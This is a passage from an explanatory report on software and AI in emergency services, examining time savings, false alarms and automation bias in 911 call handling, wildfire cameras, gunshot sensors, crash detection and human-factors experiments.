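The Sparks figures come from Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*, part of a commercially sponsored series. They cover only the first two weeks.

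Aurelian's claim appears in TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*. SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant*, a page from a dispatch agency in Washington state, attributes almost the same figures to the experience of "similar agencies". SECOMM published the page before its own system had started, so the page is not an independent measurement.

Arlington's figure, from Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025), is the most relevant to 911 callers because it counts calls that no longer reach the emergency line. The comparison is between the first quarter of 2025 and the previous year. But software may not deserve all the credit. The county's own paper, *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, lists several measures, one of which was to hire an outside company to handle notices about cars towed from private property. (A PSAP,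 or public safety answering point, is a centre that answers 911 calls.)

The hours saved also don't subtract the time people spend checking the software's work. In Anoka County, dispatchers check its transcripts for accuracy, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*. Jonesboro Right Now reported that during Lezle's two-day trial in September 2026, dispatchers were to monitor the system at all times and could force a transfer if it mishandled a call. A dispatcher monitoring Lezle's conversations is not entirely free to take the next 911 call.

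There is much less evidence on answer times. In WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, Norfolk's 911 manager thinks the software could eventually contribute to faster responses, but he gives no data showing that it has. Sparks is still monitoring its answer times. An Anoka County dispatcher spoke of answering emergency calls "even a couple seconds faster", but the system had not yet fully launched. Her estimate is plausible, given the calculation above, but it isn't a measurement. A useful measurement would compare 911 answer times at the same hours of the week before and after the software was introduced, and report how many call-takers were on duty. A daily average would be less useful because it would include many quiet hours with no time to save.

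An automated answer can also delay needed help. In its early days, Lezle told some callers reporting a car crash to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Dispatchers reported such errors to their administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmer. Lezle transfers callers to a dispatcher when they say certain words, including "emergency", "breathing" and "fire". KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) also describes transfers triggered by words such as "fire". A driver who says only that another car has hit hers uses none of these three words. Lezle can also transfer a call based on the caller's answers to its questions, but that safeguard evidently failed in these cases too. Nobody has published how many callers these errors affected, so the harm can't be compared with the 70 hours saved.

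### Duplicate reports of a crash

New Orleans limits its software to the moments when a queue has already formed. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, describes the two conditions. Every operator has to be busy, and the new 911 call has to come from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported and to which responders are already on their way. (The first version of the article, Shreveport Times' *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), gave a much broader impression with its headline, which continued "instead of a human".)

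The software asks whether the caller is ringing about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue to speak to a person. Callers who say yes hear that the centre knows about the accident. They should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and otherwise they may hang up. The centre logs and records the call either way, so detectives can contact the caller later.

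This addresses much of the earlier worry about sending everyone near a motorway crash to a recording. A caller with a different emergency can reach a person by saying no, or anything the software doesn't recognise as yes. Tyler warns that speech recognition may fail with strong accents, but here such a failure would usually delay the caller by a few seconds without stopping them from speaking to a person. The remaining risk is that someone calling about a second crash nearby mistakes it for the one in the question, says yes and hangs up.

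The design also saves time when it matters, because the software acts only when the centre is busy. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the 911 centre and has used the tool for two years, calls it a success, but Tyler reports no answer times from before or after its introduction. Because the centre logs even the calls that end with the software, it could check how much sooner other 911 callers now reach an operator after a crash.

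## How much time do automatic detection and mapping save, and at what rate of false alarms?

The New Orleans software handles only crashes that somebody has already reported. Cameras, microphones and phones can also search for emergencies that nobody has reported yet. The possible saving is much larger there, because a fire on an empty ridge can burn for an hour before anyone sees it. But a sensor reacts to whatever resembles its target, so a person usually has to sort real events from false ones. The time gained is therefore

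time gained = time of first human report − (time of alert + time needed to confirm it)

Published lead times usually leave out the time it takes to confirm a detection. They also depend heavily on how soon people would have noticed the event without the system, which may be within seconds on a city street or never in a remote canyon.

### Wildfire cameras in California

CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency, receives smoke alerts from ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,300 cameras that the University of California San Diego runs. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026), the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and Caulfield, in *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, between them describe these steps:

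1. A camera on a mountaintop, tower or roof turns through 360 degrees every two minutes, taking pictures as it goes.
2. Software from the company DigitalPath searches the pictures for smoke and combines views of the same plume from several cameras into one alert.
3. The alert reaches a CAL FIRE command centre with an estimated location and a percentage for the software's certainty.
4. An operator checks whether the picture shows a wildfire, a farmer burning crop waste or fog moving through a valley.
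5. The centre decides how many crews and aircraft to send.

Accounts differ on whether staff review an alert before dispatch begins. Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's staff chief of intelligence, told Heydenfeldt (2025), in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*, that trained staff review and validate all alerts. But he told Climate Central that when a detection arrives, "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it." Both statements can be true if crews ready their engines while an operator studies the image. That would be closer to management by exception than the usual description of the system suggests.

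Several sources count how often the software detects a fire before the public reports it. UC San Diego's *Watching for Wildfire* covers the first season, and Rogers's *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* gives CAL FIRE's figures for 2024. SeLegue gives two figures for 2025, in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) and SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*.

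| Period | Fires detected | Detected before a 911 call or other public report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First season | more than 1,200 | more than 30% | UC San Diego |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | Rogers |
| 2025 | not stated | 915 | KBIA |
| 2025 | 3,600 | more than 50% | SecurityInfoWatch |

The two figures for 2025 must count different things, because half of 3,600 is 1,800, nearly twice 915. The smaller figure may cover only land for which the state is responsible. Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, attributes "over 900" early detections to state lands in *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention and cutting-edge firefighting technology*. The larger figure comes from an announcement by Axis, which makes the cameras. The figure of 915 is safer to use until CAL FIRE explains the difference.

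The percentages are easy to misread because most exclude fires that the software never found. CAL FIRE had 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction in 2024, and the software detected 636 of them, or about 8%, before the first call. Infobae, relaying the New York Times, reports that AI has been first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023, which is hard to believe as a share of all fires. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) gives 22% for 2024, but that matches the share of fires the cameras detected at all, whether before or after the first call.

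According to Heydenfeldt, the 636 detections "before the first 911 call" were those that came before a record was created in the dispatch computer. A caller may already have been talking to a call-taker by then, so some of the lead times could be very short.

The long lead times come from individual fires. Climate Central describes a fire near Fresno that a camera spotted 20 minutes before the first call. The longest lead was two and a half hours, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article from Microsoft, which helps fund the project. Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, report an average from an Arizona utility that uses cameras from the company Pano AI. The utility estimates that it hears of a fire about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. A few fires in very remote places could account for much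 of that average.

Automatic detection has a much smaller advantage over a person watching for smoke. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) tested a different detector on 869 smoke events over two months and found it 2 minutes 57 seconds faster on average than a human operator. Most of the 45 minutes saved in Arizona may therefore come from monitoring the forest at all.

### How many smoke alerts are false

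The most direct evidence on ALERTCalifornia's false alarms comes from its first two months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023), the software alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and 77 of them turned out to be fires, a positive predictive value of 60%. Mori cites the 77 fires without mentioning the other 51 alerts.

The share of all alerts that are wildfires could be much lower. Caulfield, writing for the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023, reports that DigitalPath's system reduced about 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts. In 2024 the cameras picked up between four and five fires a day. If there were still about 100 alerts a day, about one in 22 would have been a wildfire by CAL FIRE's count. This estimate is rough because DigitalPath also received images from other states, and because an alert about a controlled burn correctly identifies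 smoke even if no crew is needed.

Even so, 100 alerts a day spread over 21 command centres is about five each. If each check took a minute, operators across the state would together spend only 22 minutes for every fire found. Filtering keeps the number of alerts this low. The detector in the 2022 test wrongly flagged 7.5% of smoke-free images in its validation set, and at that rate 8 million images a day would produce about 600,000 false flags.

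Developers can remove some false alarms without making the software less sensitive everywhere. Rogers reports that they trained the ALERTCalifornia software to ignore steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County. Pano AI's early systems flagged a snow blower as smoke, and the company has a person review every alert before sending it to a customer. Falko Kuester, one of ALERTCalifornia's leaders, has said that the team would "rather not miss anything" that could become an extreme event.

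The software still misses many fires. The cameras can't see through mountains or to the bottom of a canyon, and they cover 80 to 85% of California, according to Firehouse. They also help staff identify false reports from people. In Santa Barbara County, someone reported a boat on fire, and staff saw on the cameras that it was a bank of sea fog, which the software hadn't flagged.

It is harder to establish whether earlier notice leads to smaller fires. On 6 July 2025 the software raised an alert at 2:33 a.m. for a fire near Auburn, and crews put it out within an area 30 feet square before anyone had called 911. But many small fires would have stayed small anyway, and a fire in damp grass at night is unlikely to destroy a town. Neal Driscoll, who founded the network, estimates that the Trotter Fire of 2023, which stopped at 52 acres, might have spread to nearly 4,000 without the cameras. He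 can't check this estimate against the same fire without cameras. Early detection could do little in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, because residents reported them almost at once and hurricane-force winds drove the flames.

Researchers could test this by comparing fires just inside the cameras' view with fires just outside it, in similar weather and vegetation and at similar distances from a fire station. The Manchester study made a similar comparison between crimes on either side of a police boundary.

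### Damage maps after hurricanes

Emergency managers already know when a hurricane has hit, but they need to find out which buildings are damaged. The useful measure of speed is therefore the time from when an aircraft photographs the area to when an official has a map to act on.

Manzini, Murphy and colleagues at Texas A&M University developed software to assess building damage, and responders used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) calls this the first known operational use of a damage-assessment model with pictures from small drones. A drone team photographs an area, and a computer lays existing building outlines over the images. The model then assigns each building a damage class, and people correct outlines that are in the wrong place.

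| Hurricane | Where | Images | Buildings assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debby, category 1 | Suwannee County | 14.1 GB | 222 |
| Helene, category 4 | Lafayette and Taylor counties | 7.0 GB | 193 |

The model took 18 minutes for all 415 buildings, or 2.6 seconds each. An analyst could hardly match that speed, but the figure covers only computing time, not the flight, image transfer or human corrections. There is also no accompanying measurement of how long analysts would have taken with the same images.

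The corrections matter because misaligned outlines reduced the model's performance by at least 39.1%. An outline a few metres off leads the model to assess part of a garden or the neighbour's roof. People had to move the outlines by hand, which delayed decisions. The pictures also varied greatly in detail, from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres of ground per pixel, which reduced performance.

The 39.1% figure doesn't show how many intact buildings the model marked as damaged, or how many damaged buildings it marked as intact. An intact house marked "destroyed" wastes an inspector's visit, while a family whose wrecked house is marked undamaged may wait longer for help. An official who uses the map needs both error rates, measured on images of the quality that drones capture after a storm.

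The Florida deployments couldn't show much about outcomes. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (2025) explains that agencies sent the drones out for their own purposes and the researchers used whatever suitable pictures resulted. It also describes one crewed flight over Tioga County, Pennsylvania, that produced 456 GB of images, more than 20 times the amount in the table. Moving that much data could easily take longer than classifying the buildings.

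### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a neighbourhood to detect and locate possible gunfire. Reviewers at the company listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police. Officers then drive to the location and look for a victim, a witness or shell casings, so a false alert takes far more time than a glance at a screen.

New York City's comptroller audited several months of ShotSpotter gunshot alerts from 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed a shooting after 13% of them (New York City Comptroller, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed Shooting Occurred*, 2024). The Independent reports a range of 8 to 20% across the months, and 13% for the 940 alerts in June 2023. At that rate, officers respond to almost seven alerts without confirming a shooting for each one they confirm.

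Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits* reports that SoundThinking said the audit focused on the wrong metrics. The company is partly right, because an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. Someone may fire into the air and drive off, leaving nothing for the police to find. The 13% is therefore better read as the minimum share of alerts that were real gunfire, and the comptroller's office went too far when it later described the other 87% as "car backfires and other loud noises". But officers spend as much time on a real shot that leaves no trace as on a firework, and the audit found that they had spent thousands of hours on unconfirmed alerts.

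The contract helps to explain why the reviewers don't filter out more false alarms. It set targets for avoiding missed incidents, which ShotSpotter met most of the time, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found no standard for how many alerts led to confirmed shootings. Rejecting a real gunshot counts against the company, but passing a firework takes up police time instead, so even a careful reviewer has reason to send on a doubtful recording. The Comptroller's office later declined to register a renewal of the contract, but for procedural reasons and not because of the audit, according to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

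BK Reader's *Audit finds NYPD's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system is faulty* reports that the auditors also found the police department had substantially overstated the reduction in response times. A fair comparison would take shootings that produced both an alert and a 911 call, and measure how long after the shot each would have brought officers to the scene. A real gain could matter, since responding faster helped police in Manchester solve more crimes, but it would have to be large enough to make up for the hours officers were unavailable to anyone else.

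### Crash detection on ski slopes

In September 2022 Apple released a phone that calls 911 when its sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash. Apple's watches already did something similar for hard falls. The phone first sounds a warning and gives its owner 10 seconds to cancel, according to Android Authority. This is management by exception, since the phone makes the call unless its owner stops it. The safeguard often failed on ski slopes because skiers didn't hear or feel the warning through their clothes.

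Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from four ski areas in one weekend, and none involved an emergency, The Colorado Sun reports. The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* gives the 911 centre's monthly totals as 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*, and a Pennsylvania centre took up to 20 automated calls a day, according to 9to5Mac.

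If one in 25 alerts had been real, a run of 71 false calls would occur about 5% of the time, so the run doesn't prove that the alerts were worthless. But Trina Dummer, the Summit County centre's interim director, didn't think the centre had ever had a real emergency from one of these calls.

Dummer's staff followed up every automated call anyway. A call-taker rang the phone back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the coordinates. In KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023), Dummer says the centre was diverting essential resources from people who needed them to "a feature on a phone." An automated call might keep one of two call-takers busy when an injured skier called.

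Yet the feature could save a lot of time for someone who is alone and unconscious. Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, asked skiers to leave it on. In AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers*, she gives the example of a skier who hits a tree and lies out of sight. Her centre got only three to five automatic calls a day, which probably made them easier to tolerate. Some ski resorts asked visitors to either update their devices or turn the feature off.

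Apple says that its late-2022 updates were meant to reduce false calls and that it has gathered feedback from 911 centres. The Colorado total still rose in January. That doesn't show that the updates failed, because there may have been more skiers, more of them may have had the new phone, and some may not have installed the update. Calls per thousand skiers with updated phones would be a better measure than a monthly total.

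Apple also says that crash and fall detection have helped to save several lives. The gunshot audit and the Florida damage maps support claims only about getting information earlier, and in New York even how much earlier is disputed. The evidence for better outcomes is strongest for the wildfire cameras, because crews have put out fires that nobody had phoned in. For both the phones and the cameras, however, the evidence consists of individual cases, with no comparison to show how often the outcome would have been worse without detection.

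### How false alarms wear down the response

An operator learns how far to trust a system from the alerts she has recently seen. If 60% of alerts are real, as in the early California figures, ten in a row will all be false about once in 10,000 runs of ten. If only 13% are real, this will happen about one time in four. For the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alerts, which had a positive predictive value of 17.8%, it would happen about one time in seven. A dispatcher can therefore come to believe that the alerts are always wrong even when the system is working as designed.

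Most field evidence on what happens next comes from hospitals. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of alarms need no clinical action, according to figures in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. A survey of nurses in children's and newborn intensive care, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, compared their alarm-fatigue scores with the share of alarms that needed no action:

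| Alarms needing no action | Mean fatigue score |
|---|---|
| under 30% | 27.6 |
| 30 to 50% | 31.2 |
| over 70% | 35.4 |

Nurses' fatigue scores rose with the share of useless alarms, although the differences at the top of the range were not statistically significant. This is suggestive, but the nurses reported their own fatigue, and the survey didn't measure their response times. Fatigue may also lead nurses to judge more alarms useless, which could explain part of the association.

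Interviews show more clearly how staff stop responding to alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that when the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, she just silenced it. Another nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so the staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal." Silencing a useless alarm had also removed a warning the staff needed, though interviews can't show how common such events are.

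Dispatch centres don't necessarily start ignoring automated calls after repeated false alarms. In Colorado, staff kept checking every automated call long after they had come to expect false alarms, because the centre did not allow them to disregard any. A firm rule can therefore keep people responding, at least for a winter, but deputies and ski patrollers spend hours on the checks. Nor can a rule guarantee that staff will make later call-backs as promptly or carefully as the first.

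Misses affect attention differently from false alarms. A false alarm takes the operator's time immediately and makes the next alert less believable, so it mainly weakens her response to alerts. A miss takes none of her time when it happens, and its effect depends on whether she finds out. If she learns that the smoke detector missed a fire in a canyon, she has good reason to watch that canyon herself, which helps with the next fire but leaves less time for other work. If she never hears about the fire, she trusts the absence of alerts more than she should and becomes complacent.

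This complicates the choice of a threshold. Lowering it to avoid missing a fire or a shooting, as the ALERTCalifornia team and New York's contract both favour, leaves an operator fewer events to find herself but gives her more false alerts. If she becomes slow to respond, she will miss some of the extra events that the software catches. If sensitivity rises from 85% to 95% but the share of correct alerts she acts on falls from 95% to 85%, she acts on no more flagged events than before.

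## How far does attention fall when software helps?

The last example only assumed that the operator's response to alerts would fall. Researchers have measured how people's performance changes when software helps them, mostly in simulations with nurses, weather forecasters, pathologists and students.

As with weak and strong automation bias, an operator may do worse because she looks at less of the evidence or because she makes worse decisions with the evidence she sees. Most experiments count only right and wrong answers. To tell the two failures apart, researchers need a record of where people looked, which screens they opened or what they asked, and few keep one.

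### Nurses with a prediction on the screen

The closest of these experiments to emergency work took place at Ohio State University. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely in a simulation. Each participant assessed ten cases taken from the past records of intensive-care patients. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. In some conditions, the software added a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

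*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to the patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without software, they did 53 to 67% better when the software's predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

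A loss can exceed 100% because the baseline is how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart on their own. For example, if a nurse without software gives emergency patients three points more concern than the others, a 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss closes the gap, so her ratings no longer show who is in danger. A 120% loss reverses it, so she is slightly more worried about the patients who are fine.

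Average performance can also mislead a buyer. If every prediction were either of the best kind (a gain of about 60%) or of the worst kind (a loss of about 108%), software that was right 64% of the time would leave average performance unchanged. Software that was right 90% of the time would raise the average by about 43%, which most hospitals would welcome, but patients in the other 10% of cases would be less safe than without it.

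The misleading predictions did the most damage on some routine cases that the software struggled with but nurses handled easily on their own. Nurses who saw a misleading prediction on these cases consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, although they should have been able to catch the software's errors. The earlier calculation about two imperfect checkers depended on h, the share of the software's misses that a dispatcher catches herself. A centre that measured h by testing dispatchers without the software would probably overestimate it.

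The researchers favour the view that the nurses judged the information worse, rather than looking at it less. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants were still trying and hadn't knowingly left the decision to the software, but couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Ratings of concern aren't enough to confirm this, though, because a nurse who skims the laboratory results after seeing a low percentage may give the same rating as one who reads them carefully and then discounts them.

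The experiment had 462 participants, far more than the 20 to 30 in the researchers' usual projects. The percentages describe how a wrong prediction affects a nurse's judgement, not how often a hospital should expect one, because the researchers wanted to test people with good, mediocre and poor predictions. Most participants were still learning to judge patients. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about people who have done the job for years.

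Working emergency nurses describe themselves as more careful than this. In interviews for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, most said they check AI results by hand, and one said that AI "cannot replace our clinical judgment." They may well do these checks, but the Ohio State participants also had the patient's data in front of them, and it didn't protect them. People can also be badly wrong about how software affects their work. AI Frontiers cites an experiment by the research organisation METR in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

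### Whether explanations help

Adding the Ohio State annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. The annotations marked the data that mattered for each patient, in an attempt to show operators the reasons behind a prediction and help them tell when it was wrong. On their own, the annotations helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but less strongly. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away." A less conspicuous display might have drawn less attention away from the annotations.

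Other medical studies point in a similar direction. In one reported by Healthcare Dive, AI models made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate, and explanations improved accuracy slightly further. When the researchers used a systematically biased model instead, accuracy fell, and the explanations did not significantly help.

A newer experiment suggests that AI explanations can do harm. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that primary care physicians and people without clinical training judged medical images. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a large language model's explanations raised participants' confidence even when the model was wrong, and participants often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong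 advice better than the others did, and performed best when they saw only the prediction.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (*AI and Society*) and found that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A dispatcher would also have to read the explanation while listening to a caller.

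### Forecasters who kept the dangerous storms

Weather forecasters have worked with a more flexible arrangement, in which they could choose how much to leave to the software. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes tests with 30 forecasters from the US National Weather Service. Each spring from 2014 to 2017, forecasters spent a week at a test facility issuing warnings for thunderstorms. Some storms were happening at the time, and others were recordings played back as if live.

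The software outlined each storm on a map, predicted its path and estimated the probability of severe weather, with an update about every two minutes. After the 2015 tests, the researchers settled on four levels of automation:

| Level | Who outlines the threatened area | Who sets speed, direction, probability and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | forecaster | forecaster |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | forecaster | software for at least some of them |
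| 3. Automated geometry | software | software, unless the forecaster overrides it |
| 4. Automated forecast | software | software |

Forecasters mostly chose a level according to the danger, leaving storms below the official threshold for severe weather at level 4 and returning the most severe ones to level 1. Tornado forecasts, however, stayed manual because in 2015 the software marked so many possible tornadoes that forecasters ended up deleting its outlines and starting again. They could manage this work by hand because few tornado warnings are usually in force at once. In about 97% of cases, a local forecast office has no more than five at its busiest moment.

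Leaving the weak storms to software seems a sensible use of limited attention. If a forecast takes a minute to revise by hand, a forecaster could match the software's two-minute updates for only two storms. But it works only if somebody notices when a weak storm becomes dangerous. Karstens and colleagues observed that changes in severity determined when a forecaster needed to take over or let go. They didn't measure how quickly forecasters noticed such changes, or how many they missed.

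The effect on workload was mixed. In 2014, before the later versions of the software, forecasters took between 30 seconds and two minutes to create a forecast. Over the following years, they had more steps to complete and their explanations for emergency managers grew longer over each week, but they still worked at an acceptable speed. Updating a forecast took less time than creating one. Thunderstorm forecasts, where the software could help, took less time than the manual tornado forecasts, but the software may not be the reason, since tornadoes may need more thought.

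The software also created work when it lost track of a storm. When a storm split, merged or grew, the software would delete its outline or replace it with a new one. Forecasters responded by tracking storms themselves, which brought back the heavy workload of the first year. A repair tool in 2016 let them pass the old forecast to the new outline. It worked well on days with a few separate storms. On days when storms kept merging and splitting, forecasters had to make repairs repeatedly, at the times when they had the least attention to spare. A better tracking method in 2017 seemed to reduce the problem.

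The evidence on quality is encouraging but indirect. Earlier work by Karstens's group found that the software's probabilities were more reliable than the forecasters' and gave false alarms over a smaller area, although the forecasters did better on the standard verification scores. A companion analysis of the thunderstorm software found hit rates similar to those of official warnings. Neither result shows how well a forecaster and the software did together. In the tests, no comparison group worked the same storms without software, and the published statistics on forecasters come from logs of what they clicked. So the study is good evidence about how experts divide the work when they are free to choose, but it can't show whether their attention fell.

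### Missed failures in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliable software makes people miss its failures. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored a set of gauges and corrected any fault. Participants were supposed to catch the faults that the software occasionally missed.

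The software caught a constant share of faults for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at catching faults the software missed. But when watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught the missed faults very well, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

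*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a research report from the year before, gives more detail on an experiment of the same kind with 24 adults. The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. The constant software caught 14 of them for half of its group and 9 for the other half, while the variable software alternated between 14 and 9. Participants had ten seconds to notice each fault the software missed.

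After 40 minutes, people with variable software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of people with constant software stayed low throughout. It made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9. The participants seem to have become complacent because the software was predictable, not because it was especially good. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

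The variable group also did better when the researchers counted the faults caught by person and software together. A rough calculation shows how this could happen:

- Variable software caught 72% of faults on average. With a person catching 80% of the rest, the pair caught about 94%.
- The better constant software caught 87.5% alone. To reach 94%, the person would have had to catch 55% of the rest.

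The result shows that a purchaser can buy more accurate software and get worse performance from the operator and the software together. Making dispatch software erratic on purpose would still be a mistake, because it would miss more emergencies whenever the operator was busy.

The experiment's instructions probably made the effect larger. The researchers told participants that the software could fail and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should concentrate on steering and fuel. Participants who looked away from the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. A dispatcher's competing tasks have a similar effect.

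A later experiment with 12 people moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, but those with constant software still missed failures. This makes it less certain that the earlier participants missed failures just because they weren't looking. The people in the later experiment may have been looking elsewhere, or they may have looked at the gauges without taking the readings in. Putting an alert panel in the middle of a dispatcher's main screen may not be enough to make her check it.

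*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft, some with gauges alone and some with gauges and an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. These misses were errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations even though the gauges, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted them. The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses, but the students had less to lose from a missed event than an ambulance dispatcher has.

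When the software fails, an operator has to take over without having followed the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, using a navigation task with a computer adviser. After the adviser failed, people who understood their situation less well took longer to decide. Participants understood the situation better when they had made more of the decisions themselves. Following the software had probably made people passive, which fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators.

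Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in the meta-analysis *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed and understood less of what was going on. These losses grew most sharply when software went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do. In a dispatch room, that boundary lies roughly between software that transcribes "he's making a snoring noise" and software that recommends a priority code. Because the tasks varied across experiments, this is a general tendency, and a centre could not use it as an exact threshold.

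### Ten seconds on the clock

Dispatchers work faster than most of the people in these experiments. Time pressure could make them rely more on software, because they have less chance to check it, but it could also make them ignore software that takes time to read. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

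Rosbach and colleagues ran the pathology experiment mentioned earlier, in which experts sometimes gave up a correct answer for the software's wrong one. The 28 participants, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with the software's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between their estimates and the true percentage.

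| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With software | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The software made the experts more accurate overall. It may also have reduced the harm from hurrying. The countdown added 1.7 points to their error without software and 0.5 with it, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. Under the countdown, the experts moved further towards the software's estimate, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Some of that extra reliance was reasonable, because the software was helping them.

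There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, or about 7% of the estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these errors more severe, because their average distance from the truth rose from 19.4 points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so much that the 8.4-point difference is less than one and a half standard errors, and chance could easily produce it.

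The 7% figure is also an imprecise measure of how readily experts give way to software that is wrong. It could be too low because it counts harmful switches as a share of all 560 estimates made with software, including those where the software was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If, for example, the expert had started out right and the software had been wrong in a quarter of those estimates, the experts would have given way in 27% of such cases. The figure could also be too high, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers. Some of the 38 harmful switches may have been ordinary inconsistency that happened to agree with the software, and nobody repeated the task without software to measure that inconsistency.

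The ten-second countdown resembles management by exception, where a dispatcher might have ten seconds to cancel an ambulance. But the pathologists could see the whole image from the start, while a dispatcher may still be waiting for the caller to answer. Rosbach and colleagues add that real pressure in pathology comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a timer. Dispatchers also face pressure from the number of calls waiting, and it lasts all night.

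### Unaided skill after routine use

People who use software every day may get worse at working without it. That would matter most in an outage, but also on every call where the software misses something and the dispatcher can catch it only by listening.

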